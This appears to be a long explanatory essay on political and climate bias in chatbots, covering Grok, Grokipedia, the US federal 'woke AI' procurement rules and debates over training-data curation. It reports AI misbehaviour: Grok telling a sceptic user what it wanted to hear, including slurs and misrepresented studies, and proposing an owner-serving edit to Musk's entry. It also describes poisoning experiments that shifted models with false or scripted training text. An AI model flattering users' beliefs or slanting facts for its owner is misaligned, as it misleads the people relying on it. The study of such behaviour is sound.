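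By late 2025 Grok seems to have answered ordinary climate questions well. In *Consensus machines*, the climate scientist Hausfather (2025) found even Grok consistently accurate on climate science. He saw that people arguing on X often asked it to settle a scientific question and got an answer they didn't want. This is the best evidence that Grok sometimes meets xAI's stated aim, since many of its users, and at times its owner, would have preferred other answers.

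During the COP30 climate conference in November 2025, the campaign group Global Witness tested ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok with two invented users. One trusted mainstream institutions, and the other was a sceptic who preferred alternative sources, according to the AI Incident Database. Grok did much worse with the sceptic. It called people attending the conference "globalist parasites" and misrepresented studies, according to The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025).

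The two findings are compatible because Hausfather looked at public exchanges, while Global Witness told Grok what its user believed. The UNESCO tests found similar sycophancy in every model challenged, so this fault is not unique to Grok or to Musk's politics.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI launched on October 27, 2025, is the closest public counterpart to Musk's rewriting plan. Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out* reports that Musk called it a necessary step towards "understanding the Universe". He said programmers had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify, and delete". Grokipedia opened with about 885,000 articles and now has more than 6 million. It is unknown whether xAI trains Grok on them.

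More than half of Grokipedia's entries largely follow Wikipedia, sometimes word for word, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Grok rewrote a smaller share much more heavily, often on sensitive subjects. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports, from the same investigation, that 85.3% of Grokipedia's pages in the controversial category cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53% on Wikipedia.

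That comparison has two weaknesses. Wikipedia's editors drew up the list of unreliable sources, and Musk disputes their judgement. Grokipedia's articles are also much longer, which gives each one more chances to cite a bad source. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) accounts for length by measuring the share of citations that go to low-quality sources. In articles on members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament, that share still tended to be larger in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia.

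In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), the founder of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reviewed two Grokipedia articles about himself. One merged him with a baseball player of the same name, and he found 32 errors in the other, which was 5,600 words long. Adair still thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grokipedia. Grok found details and context that human editors had missed, while Wikipedia's article about him was short and free of errors but included no criticism of his work.

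### Politicians' biographies

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* compared the neutrality of the two encyclopedias using 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. Four language models rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favor. They rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. Grokipedia was particularly favorable to politicians on the economic right, while Wikipedia was particularly favorable to socially liberal ones.

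The percentages depend heavily on the judge. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of all articles neutral, and Claude only 25%. But all four judges found more bias in Grokipedia, including Grok, which comes from the same company. The difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. When the researchers removed their Wikipedia-inspired definition of neutrality from the instructions for a sample of articles, about 86% of the ratings stayed the same.

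A study from November 2026 looked for the pattern behind such differences. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 current and former US politicians from the two main parties. They had a classifier estimate, for each sentence, the probability that its author supported conservatives and the probability that its author supported liberals. An article's lean is:

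average probability of supporting conservatives − average probability of supporting liberals

The shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's, so a positive number means Grokipedia's version sounds more conservative. For example, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed an abortion ban in 2019. Grokipedia begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier's estimate that the author supports conservatives rises from almost 0 to almost 1.

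In the first sample, from February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies had moved right, by an average of 0.126. Democrats' biographies hardly moved on average. The results for these politicians were almost the same in November.

The researchers then matched 1,022 of the politicians to a standard score of how liberal or conservative their votes in Congress had been. Grokipedia's lean rose about twice as steeply with this score as Wikipedia's did. The average shift was:

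0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A conservative with a score of 0.5 would therefore move right by about 0.18, and a liberal with a score of −0.5 would move left by about 0.05. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favoring a party. But their formula also includes a shift to the right. A politician with a score of zero moves right by 0.067, and only those with scores below about −0.3 move left.

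They found no sign that Grokipedia gave extra help to politicians Musk had backed. In races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000, the biographies of 27 Republicans shifted right by an average of 0.172. The average shift was 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference is small enough to be chance, but with so few politicians, the test could have missed modest favoritism.

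The main weakness is the classifier, which can't distinguish an author who supports a position from one who describes it. A fair article that focused on a conservative's voting record would still score as more conservative. Length alone doesn't explain the result, because the pattern held among the articles closest in length to Wikipedia's. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may be writing about each politician the way that politician's supporters would. This would resemble what the chatbot did for Global Witness's sceptic, although nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

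### Five months without updates

Readers can suggest changes to Grokipedia, but Grok decides whether to accept them. Grok also proposes its own edits. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in January 2026, one day after the release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that mentioned Musk several times, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that he had never appeared in the Epstein files.

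Grokipedia then stopped reviewing suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found almost no decisions after April 24. They submitted a simple, well-sourced edit saying that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, and it joined the queue. None of the text had changed on the roughly 480 pages that had archived copies from before and after April 24. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

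Grokipedia's record of earlier edits is unreliable too. After an apparent mass rewrite on March 14, the site relabeled many accepted suggestions as rejected, even where the new text seemed to include them, so outsiders can't easily trace who changed an article or why. Mistakes can also spread to other AI systems. An analysis published in March 2026 found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in their answers, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia.

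A pause like this is a particular problem for an article on climate change, because the main figures change every year. If Grokipedia's climate article, like the rest, wasn't updated, it missed every temperature update published between late April and late September. The large comparisons of politicians' biographies don't show whether the article describes the trend and its cause correctly. But Grokipedia has tended to use weaker sources on controversial subjects like climate change, so readers have reason to check the article's claims against the IPCC or WMO.

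Wikipedia's climate articles contain mistakes too. CAAD's *COP LOOK LISTEN ISSUE 09* (2025) reports that in 2022 Wikipedia volunteers reviewed 143 climate articles in languages other than English and found outdated science or misinformation in about 50. The volunteers corrected or removed most of it themselves. A Grokipedia reader who finds an outdated warming figure has to ask Grok to change it, and from April to September 2026 Grok did not respond to these requests.

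## The US federal order against "woke AI"

The US government has tried to influence chatbots as a customer. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It doesn't regulate models sold to anyone else, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant" to do that. But a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may change it for both.

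### The two principles

Agencies may buy only models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". It must also acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Without the word "reliable", any contrary claim on the web could oblige a model to hedge on climate questions. The order doesn't define the word or name anyone to decide which information qualifies.

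The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

That last exception lets vendors meet part of the second principle through disclosure. Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to accept a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents as proof that a vendor is open about its ideological judgments. A company could arguably give its chatbot an editorial line and comply by disclosing it, although the same principle also requires the model to be neutral. The disclosure option doesn't apply to the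 truth-seeking principle, so it doesn't excuse false answers.

The word "intentionally" leaves another gap in the order. In ordinary web text, Ceron and colleagues found about four documents in favor of environmental protection for every one against it. A developer who trains on that text without thinking about politics hasn't intentionally encoded a political slant, even if the model then leans left.

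The order also treats some ideas as ideology in advance. Its definition of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", but researchers study whether people discriminate without meaning to. If a user asks what they have found, a truthful answer has to discuss a concept that the order lists as part of a dogma.

### What agencies must ask vendors for

OMB's director set out the details on December 11, 2025, in the memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to put the two principles into every new contract for a language model and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

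Vought set a minimum list of documents that agencies must request and a longer list for uses where they want more assurance, such as chatbots that serve the public. The minimum list includes an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad answers, and a summary "card" describing the model, system or data. The table shows how far each list covers the choices that shape a chatbot's politics.

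| Developer's choice | Minimum list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Whatever the card includes, often a summary of the training process | Steps that affect factual accuracy; any training done outside the US |
| System prompt | Nothing | Instructions, especially for questions where information is incomplete or open to interpretation |
| Output filter | Nothing | Types of output that the filters restrict |
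| Bias tests | Whatever the card includes | Results and methods, such as tests with matched political requests |

An agency that asks only for the minimum may therefore learn nothing about the system prompt or the filters. Neither list requires a vendor to name its data sources or explain its quality filters, though an agency could ask about them as steps that affect accuracy. The longer list also covers changes made to follow a foreign government's regulations, which would include China's rules on political answers.

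The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that Vought had directed vendors to measure and disclose political bias. That overstates the requirement, since bias tests appear only on the longer list. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the guidance "relatively limited" and notes that it doesn't rule out any particular model.

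But Vought did not repeat Trump's assurance that disclosure can count as compliance. Agencies collect the documents to judge for themselves whether a model follows the principles. They are also supposed to make the requirements a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem.

### How the contract terms changed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, spent most of 2026 trying to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. It published a draft in March, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and a revised draft in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two. The final version came out at the end of September (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*)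 and became mandatory on October 19.

| 2026 version | What the contractor had to do | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Test with secret benchmarks; suspend use until problems were fixed |
| June draft | Ensure that the model followed both principles | Test with benchmarks it had to reveal only when penalizing a vendor for bias |
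| Final | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | Test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content"; suspend use at any time |

GSA's March draft copied the order's ban on intentionally encoded judgments but left out both exceptions, which made it stricter than the order on this point. A vendor that openly disclosed its chatbot's editorial line could have complied with the order and still broken the contract.

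GSA also proposed in March that a model must not refuse a government request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, but said that vendors would not have to retrain it. The rule could have worked for refusals that come from a filter or system prompt, but would have done little about those learned in fine-tuning. GSA dropped it in June.

The June draft came closest to regulating curation. GSA listed the ways a contractor might introduce ideological content, including training-data selection, fine-tuning, system prompts and retrieved documents. Many contractors only resell or build on someone else's model, so they would have had to guarantee choices they had not made and might not be able to see. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will,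 2026). The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, argued that language models cannot be perfectly accurate because they produce probable answers. It asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts, according to *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

The final clause largely gave the companies what they wanted. It no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments, and it caps the vendor's share of the cost of removing the model at 25% of the order's value if an agency ends a contract for cause. Vendors must still report within seven days any material change that makes answers more biased or less truthful.

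Somewhat oddly, a contractor no longer promises neutrality under this clause, but the government can test the model for ideological content, decide what counts as ideological, and stop using the model.

Other departments wrote their own terms. In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers with a clause still closer to the original order. Contractors must test for bias, fix any systematic bias at their own expense, and give notice of changes to training data sources or content moderation that are likely to affect accuracy or neutrality. The training-data requirement applies only where the contractor knows the sources and is free to disclose them. A contractor that doesn't correct a violation in time can lose payment or the contract.

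The Pentagon followed on October 20 with template contract language that its branches can adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). In an earlier AI strategy, the department had ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called that deadline unrealistic, and the law article *Governance as a "Blocker"* describes objectivity as an undefined criterion.

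So far the public evidence covers the rules but no penalties. Harper and Will describe what contracts must contain but give no example of a vendor punished for a slanted answer.

### The Action Plan's climate clause

Trump signed the order on the day the White House released its AI Action Plan, and TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* reports that the two were meant to work together. The plan directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organizations use to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems.

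Removing the words would not directly change what chatbots say about the climate, because the framework is not training data or a list of approved answers. But it could affect chatbots indirectly, since vendors that follow the framework would have one less reason to check their models for misinformation, including false claims about warming.

Federal agencies were still using the framework in 2026. In its March draft, GSA asked for documents consistent with it, and the Department of Energy's letter requires contractors to follow it, which makes a voluntary guide binding on them. Neither the draft nor the letter specifies an edition, so they don't show whether NIST has made the deletions.

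The instruction is in tension with the order's first principle. The administration had singled out climate change alongside two subjects it regards as political. Removing a topic from a guide doesn't require denying the science, but a vendor could reasonably wonder whether officials would see an accurate climate answer as truthful or ideological.

### One question about warming and one about policy

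If a federal employee asks a chatbot how fast the Earth is warming, the order's truth-seeking principle means it should give the best estimate for human-induced warming, about 0.27 °C per decade. It should also give the range of 0.2 to 0.4 °C, because the order requires a model to acknowledge this kind of uncertainty. The order does not require it to treat the claim that warming has stopped as part of that uncertainty, because the claim contradicts the temperature record and does not come from reliable information.

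Neutrality leads to the same answer if "ideological" refers only to value judgments. Reporting a temperature trend doesn't favor any party's values, even if one party's voters doubt the trend more.

The Department of Energy's wording creates a conflict, though. It bars default answers that "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", but a correct temperature figure disadvantages the viewpoint that warming has stopped. Read literally, the clause would require false balance, which the department's own truth-seeking requirement forbids. A sensible contracting officer would read "viewpoint" more narrowly, but the contractor has to rely on the officer doing so.

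Neutrality matters more if the employee asks whether the United States should tax carbon emissions. The chatbot should give the main arguments on each side, such as lower emissions and higher energy bills, and leave the choice to the user. If the employee asks for a speech in favor of the tax, the order allows a one-sided text because the user requested it. Truth-seeking still applies to the factual claims in the speech.

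The order requires the model to be truthful and neutral, but these principles can conflict even on this question, and the order gives no rule for deciding which comes first. An accurate summary of good studies on a particular tax would help its supporters if the studies found that it would cut emissions cheaply, and its opponents if they found that it would hurt poor households. A developer worried about a test for "ideological content" might make either finding sound less certain than it is.

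The tests could make this worse, since a test with matched requests can penalize a chatbot for correcting a claim that only one side gets wrong. If the benchmark were secret, nobody outside the government could check whether the testers had allowed for this.

### The administration's case and its critics

Trump argues that developers put political goals ahead of accuracy, and that the government should not pay for the result. The order's best example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Those pictures contradicted the historical evidence, whatever one thinks of diversity policies. The order also cites a model that treated races unequally by refusing to celebrate the achievements of white people while celebrating those of other races.

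Most of the tests of current chatbots found a left slant, which also supports part of this case. A government that serves people of every party has good reason not to want software that favors one party. Trump also told OMB to allow for technical limits and to let vendors comply in different ways.

Critics mostly object that the terms are vague. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with its maker. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to the principles but called the underlying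 requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually".

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks that even the terms "accuracy" and "objectivity" leave officials some room to coerce vendors, though much less than the drafts did.

Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, makes nearly the opposite criticism of the memorandum, that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and barely examines existing contracts. Both complaints can be right, because a vague rule with weak checks may do little to find biased models while still giving officials a pretext to act against a company they dislike.

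The free-speech objection rests on the idea that a developer makes editorial choices when it decides how a chatbot should answer. The government has wide freedom to choose products for its own use, so an agency that wants a neutral assistant for its staff has a fairly strong legal position. The government has less freedom to use contracts to control speech outside that use. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that governments generally may not end a contract to punish a contractor's speech on public issues, and in 2013 that they may not use funding conditions to dictate what recipients say outside the funded program. An agency that dropped a company because of its public chatbot's answers would face objections under both rulings, if courts treated those answers as the company's speech.

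The disclosure option weakens this objection, because a company can keep its editorial choices if it reveals them. But open-ended tests strengthen it, because a company that doesn't know what the testers will call ideological may change its model for everyone as a precaution.

A dispute with Anthropic showed how much pressure the government can apply. According to 商傳媒, Trump called the company "woke" after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and ordered agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. Trump has since said he no longer considers it a security threat. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not how Claude answers political questions, so the government wasn't enforcing the order. But it gives other vendors a reason to worry about the label.

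### Laws that require disclosure to everyone

Laws in California and the European Union require developers to publish information about training data but set no standard of neutrality. A federal vendor, by contrast, may give its documents only to the agency.

California's training-data transparency act, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a high-level summary of the data used to train it. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many items they contain, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. The developer must also disclose whether it cleaned or modified the data, and why.

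That last item concerns curation directly, but a short answer can reveal very little. For example, the developers of C4 could have written that they removed pages containing obscene words. Readers would not have learned that the blocklist also removed many inoffensive pages about gay people. Dodge and colleagues discovered this only by examining the removed text.

xAI sued to block the act in December 2025. It argued that the disclosures would give away trade secrets and that the state was compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. That decision let California keep enforcing the act but did not finally settle whether it is constitutional. The case also shows that free-speech objections are not limited to rules about what a chatbot answers, since xAI raised one against a law that only requires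 a description of the data.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The EU's template requires more detail about web text than California's law does, because large developers must list the top 10% of the internet domains they copied from, ranked by the amount of content taken. Researchers could compare this list with ratings of news outlets, much as Ceron and colleagues did for open training sets. They still could not see how heavily the developer used each source, or count left-leaning and right-leaning documents without the text itself.

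Neither law covers system prompts or output filters, though federal agencies can ask about both. A summary of Grok's training data would not have shown the July 2025 changes, because xAI made them in the system prompt.

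## Whether heavy curation is itself a bias

Some critics object to a developer's curation because of how much of it there is, whatever it changes. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model trained on text as developers find it favors a particular view.
2. Removing that view takes a lot of intervention, such as deleting documents, retraining the model or blocking answers.
3. The more a developer intervenes, the more the developer's choices, and not the evidence, determine the answer.
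4. A heavily curated model is therefore biased.

Nothing in these steps depends on which view the text favored, so both political sides can use them.

### One argument, two targets

Conservatives have argued that developers who filter what a model learned from the web add a bias of their own. A defender of ChatGPT had attributed its supposed bias against the right to years of work to reduce bias against minorities, which meant "blocking some outputs". National Review (2023) took this as an admission that developers had replaced one bias with another that they preferred. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, made a similar complaint about Colorado's 2024 AI act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to prevent algorithmic bias. MeriTalk reports that he predicted developers could comply only by building a "DEI layer" into their models to block certain answers.

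Musk's critics use the same argument against his attempts to correct Grok. Lee (2025) writes in *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both* that "the data doesn't care" about culture wars and that changing Grok's answers "requires an ugly intervention". When Musk announced his plan to rewrite the training data, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called it "straight out of 1984". Marcus said Musk had failed to align Grok with his own beliefs and would now rewrite history instead, according to Raw Story's *'Far too much garbage'*.

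Lee imagines feeding a model "all the credible academic papers you can find on climate change", but someone has to decide which papers are credible, so the training data is already curated. He also expects the model to call the crisis urgent and suggest policies like those in the Green New Deal. Papers that show how fast the Earth is warming can't by themselves establish which policies a country should adopt.

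### How much is "heavy"?

The counts by Ceron and colleagues show how many left-leaning documents the developer of OLMo 3 would have to delete to leave equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning ones.

| | Sample of Dolma 3 (main pretraining set) | Example answers for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 473,837 | 144,927 |
| Left-leaning | 18,196 | 3,289 |
| Right-leaning | 10,260 | 523 |
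| Left-leaning documents to delete | 7,936 | 2,766 |
| As a share of left-leaning documents | 44% | 84% |
| As a share of all documents | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The developer deleted almost half of the left-leaning documents in the pretraining sample but left more than 98% of the whole sample untouched, so a critic and the developer could each cite an accurate figure in their favor. The two measures are even further apart in the fine-tuning set.

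The developer could also reach the same balance without deleting anything, by counting each right-leaning document in Dolma 3 about 1.77 times. Measured by deletions, this would not count as curation. By contrast, the filters behind C4 removed about 64% of the English pages before the blocklist was applied, mostly for reasons such as length and punctuation. If the amount of text removed made a model biased, those filters would bias it far more than the political deletion would.

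These totals also don't specify which documents to delete. A developer could pick them at random or start with the least accurate. Random deletion would also change how much the data covers each subject, because the two sides write about different things. Ceron and colleagues found that renewable energy, affordable housing and minority rights were more typical of left-leaning documents, while taxation, gun laws and Christianity were more typical of right-leaning ones. Deleting left-leaning documents at random might therefore leave a model with less information about how wind power works.

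Nobody has trained a model on the matched set, so it is unknown how far its answers would move.

### Is the web a fair baseline?

There is no chatbot untouched by its developer to use as a baseline. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, and a developer who chooses examples to teach it to answer has already influenced the answers. Step 3 relies on such a baseline when it treats the text as evidence and the developer's changes as interference. *How to Prevent Woke AI*, a newsletter essay, uses a similar baseline in its definition of deliberate manipulation, which makes left-leaning or right-leaning answers more likely "than the system would otherwise produce".

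A developer who leaves training text uncurated can keep a government's choices about what to promote and what to remove. Chinese state media reached an open training set through thousands of ordinary websites, and censors had removed criticism before any developer collected the text.

Even without censorship, the amount of text on each side depends partly on who writes. *Political Bias in AI* (2025) quotes a blogger called Philosophy Bear, who argues that Grok is hard to make right-wing because left-wing people produce most written text, especially online. The post adds that a chatbot roughly averages the most widely cited material, which on climate change comes largely from scientists. This average is a reasonable guide to the cause of warming, because the scientists base their writing on measurements. It is a much poorer guide to whether a carbon tax is fair, because people who write a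 lot have no special authority on fairness.

Some people on both sides reject the idea that an uncurated model is a neutral baseline. The digital rights group EFF argues that training data often contains prejudice against minorities, so forcing developers to undo their corrections would make models less accurate. But some corrections reduce accuracy, as when Google's attempt to diversify the people in Gemini's images produced female popes. From the right, The Blaze's *Trump and Elon want truth online. AI feeds on bias* says there is no "magic objective base layer" under the bias, and proposes that people create and curate a set of true facts for models to use.

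In the comparison by Ceron and colleagues, the Pile and RefinedWeb leaned further left than the more heavily curated Dolma 3. One might expect the opposite if curation were the main source of political slant. The sets also draw on different sources, though, so the comparison doesn't show that curation reduced the lean.

### Large corrections for large errors

In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that bias typically involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". On this account, a critic who calls a chatbot biased has to name the standard and show that the chatbot's answers systematically depart from it, and the number of documents the developer deleted doesn't establish either point.

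Kelly also distinguishes a biased process from a biased outcome. A review in Public Discourse (2023) gives an example of each occurring without the other. Someone who studies a single city to learn about the United States has used a biased process, but the outcome is unbiased if the city happens to be perfectly representative. To show an unbiased process producing a biased outcome, the reviewer imagines asking ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of his own work and getting one that exaggerates its importance.

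Survey researchers routinely make large corrections. If a survey reaches 800 women and 200 men in a population that is half male, they can count each man's answer four times as heavily as each woman's. This makes the survey more representative, and anyone can check the correction against a census. But it also gives a few unusual men a large effect on the result. A developer who repeated the 523 right-leaning fine-tuning examples until they matched the left-leaning ones in number would have the same problem, since each would count more than six times.

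A small intervention can create a serious bias. In February 2025, Grok received a single instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. That May, when its published instructions were to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority, a user asked how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. Grok's answer gave the figure of about 6 million but expressed skepticism about it, which the evidence did not justify. xAI blamed a programming error, while Lee thinks Grok was following its prompt.

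Heavy curation is still a reason for caution, because a developer who rewrites millions of documents has more chances to introduce mistakes than one who corrects a few, and outsiders have more to check. If the developer has no independent standard for its changes, or won't reveal it, users have good reason to be suspicious. But they still need to compare the chatbot's answers with the evidence before calling them biased.

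Kelly argues that our views on a topic influence whom we consider biased about it. This helps explain why people disagree about whether a correction is a repair or a distortion. People who think the web is mostly right about a subject will see a large correction as interference, even if others think it is overdue.

*Bias*, a review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that systematic errors aren't always biases. A referee who misunderstands a rule and applies it wrongly to both teams is incompetent, and people who once believed that the sun went around the Earth were following misleading evidence. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that repeats an old figure for global warming because most of its text is old may be misinformed without being biased. Kelly replies to such cases that he wants to capture the important idea behind the word, even if his account departs from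 ordinary usage in marginal cases. The dispute makes little difference to a developer, who needs to correct the old figure either way.

Step 3 is closer to another idea, that bias fills a gap where the evidence leaves several answers open, which philosophers call underdetermination. *In Defense of Bias*, Kelly's reply to the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson and two other critics, argues that many typical cases of bias don't fit this description. For example, a chatbot that blames recent warming on solar cycles is departing from evidence that settles the question.

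### Is a stubborn answer a true one?

Some of Musk's critics suggest that if xAI keeps trying to move Grok to the right and Grok keeps returning to the same answers, those answers may be true. The economist Paul Krugman makes this point jokingly in *The Road to MechaHitler*, writing that reality "has a well-known liberal bias".

The experiments give little support for this inference. Human-caused warming is very well established, yet fine-tuning on false claims made Llama 2 contradict many true statements about the climate, and none of the attempted repairs fully undid the damage. Judging truth by resistance to change would therefore have led to the conclusion that the false claims were partly true.

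The state-news experiment supports the same conclusion, since 6,400 scripted articles were enough to make most of the model's answers about China more favorable to the Chinese government. Current chatbots may be harder to influence than the small models in these experiments. But how hard an answer is to change seems to depend on how much text supports it, when the model learned it and how the developer tries to change it, and any of these factors can favor a false answer.

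Checking Grok's answers directly is more convincing than arguing from how hard Grok is to change. Hvylya's *Musk Tried to Build an Anti-Woke AI* summarizes an argument by the writer Dan Williams, who cites research comparing Grok with professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers when it could search the web, and it labeled Republicans' posts as misinformation more often than Democrats'. A critic can dispute the fact-checkers' judgments, but only by examining the posts.

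Musk could have made the same kind of check when he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" about political violence. Raw Story mentions a 2020 report that attributed nearly 60% of terrorist attacks and plots in the US to right-wing groups and 25% to left-wing ones, though it doesn't cover later years. If Musk had cited a newer or better count, changing Grok's answer would have been a correction, but objecting to the source alone did not justify the change.

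### Equal weight and the warming trend

Giving both sides equal weight can itself be a bias, even when a developer does it to keep its own opinions out of the result. Newspaper coverage of climate change is one example. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles about global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers. Of the 340 that dealt with the human contribution to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural variation explained everything. Another 35% presented both sides but emphasized the human role, which the researchers considered closest to the science.

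Boykoff and Boykoff defined bias as divergence from the scientific consensus, so they counted the evenly balanced articles as biased. They didn't accuse the reporters of taking a political side. Reporters often lack the time or expertise to check a scientific claim, so they quote both sides instead, which an earlier study called "a surrogate for validity checks".

Interest groups can try to increase how often a claim appears in the news. In 1998 the press obtained a draft plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups to raise doubts about climate science. One of its proposed measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised those doubts. A developer who weighted claims by how often they appeared in the news would have rewarded that kind of campaign.

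Equal weighting in training data would have a similar effect. Suppose that 95 of 100 documents said the Earth was still warming and 5 said that warming had stopped. To balance them, a developer would have to delete 90 of the accurate documents or count each inaccurate one 19 times. The model would then learn that the trend was in doubt, even though the temperature record had not changed.

Matching left-leaning and right-leaning documents is different, since most political documents don't mention the trend, but it could still introduce errors if one side is less accurate. A later study of about 5,000 articles published in 17 newspapers between 2005 and 2019 found that nine in ten accurately reported the human contribution to warming. Cosmos' *Media coverage of climate change is becoming less biased* reports that "historically conservative" outlets were significantly less accurate. A developer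 who gave these outlets more weight to balance the politics might make the chatbot's answers about climate worse. To avoid this, the developer could check factual claims separately from political positions.

### Where no measurement settles the answer

Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at 367 articles on how to respond to warming and found that 78% gave balanced coverage to options ranging from cautious, voluntary steps to urgent, mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, because they believed scientists had agreed that immediate and mandatory action was needed.

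Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that newspapers had a problem with false balance on the science, but objects that the study confused what scientists had found with what governments should do. By 2008 Max Boykoff was drawing that distinction himself. He wrote that there was clear scientific consensus on the human contribution to climate change, but that calling climate change a "serious threat" was "a judgment call" worth debating. Many scientists had called for urgent action, but their agreement on a policy doesn't make that policy a scientific finding.

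A developer can't use the temperature record to justify correcting a chatbot's answers about policy, such as whether to adopt a carbon tax. The argument that heavy curation is itself a bias looks more persuasive here, because a developer who pushes those answers in one direction is imposing a preference. But leaving the answers alone isn't neutral either, because it preserves the preferences of whoever wrote the training text.

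Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no choice could be neutral, because a moderate position is still political and taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger. They propose approximating neutrality instead, and describe eight ways to do it.

| Approximation | What happens | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The user learns nothing, and refusing only one side creates a slant |
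| Avoidance | It gives related information instead | Stating the current budget, for example, can look like approving it |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak claims can look equal to strong ones |
| Output transparency | It labels a one-sided answer as one-sided | The answer can still influence the user |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | It can't adapt to what a user needs |
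| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own politics | It can reinforce the user's mistakes |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the model's slant and its sources | The slant remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Chatbots with different slants compete | Users may get contradictory answers or misinformation |

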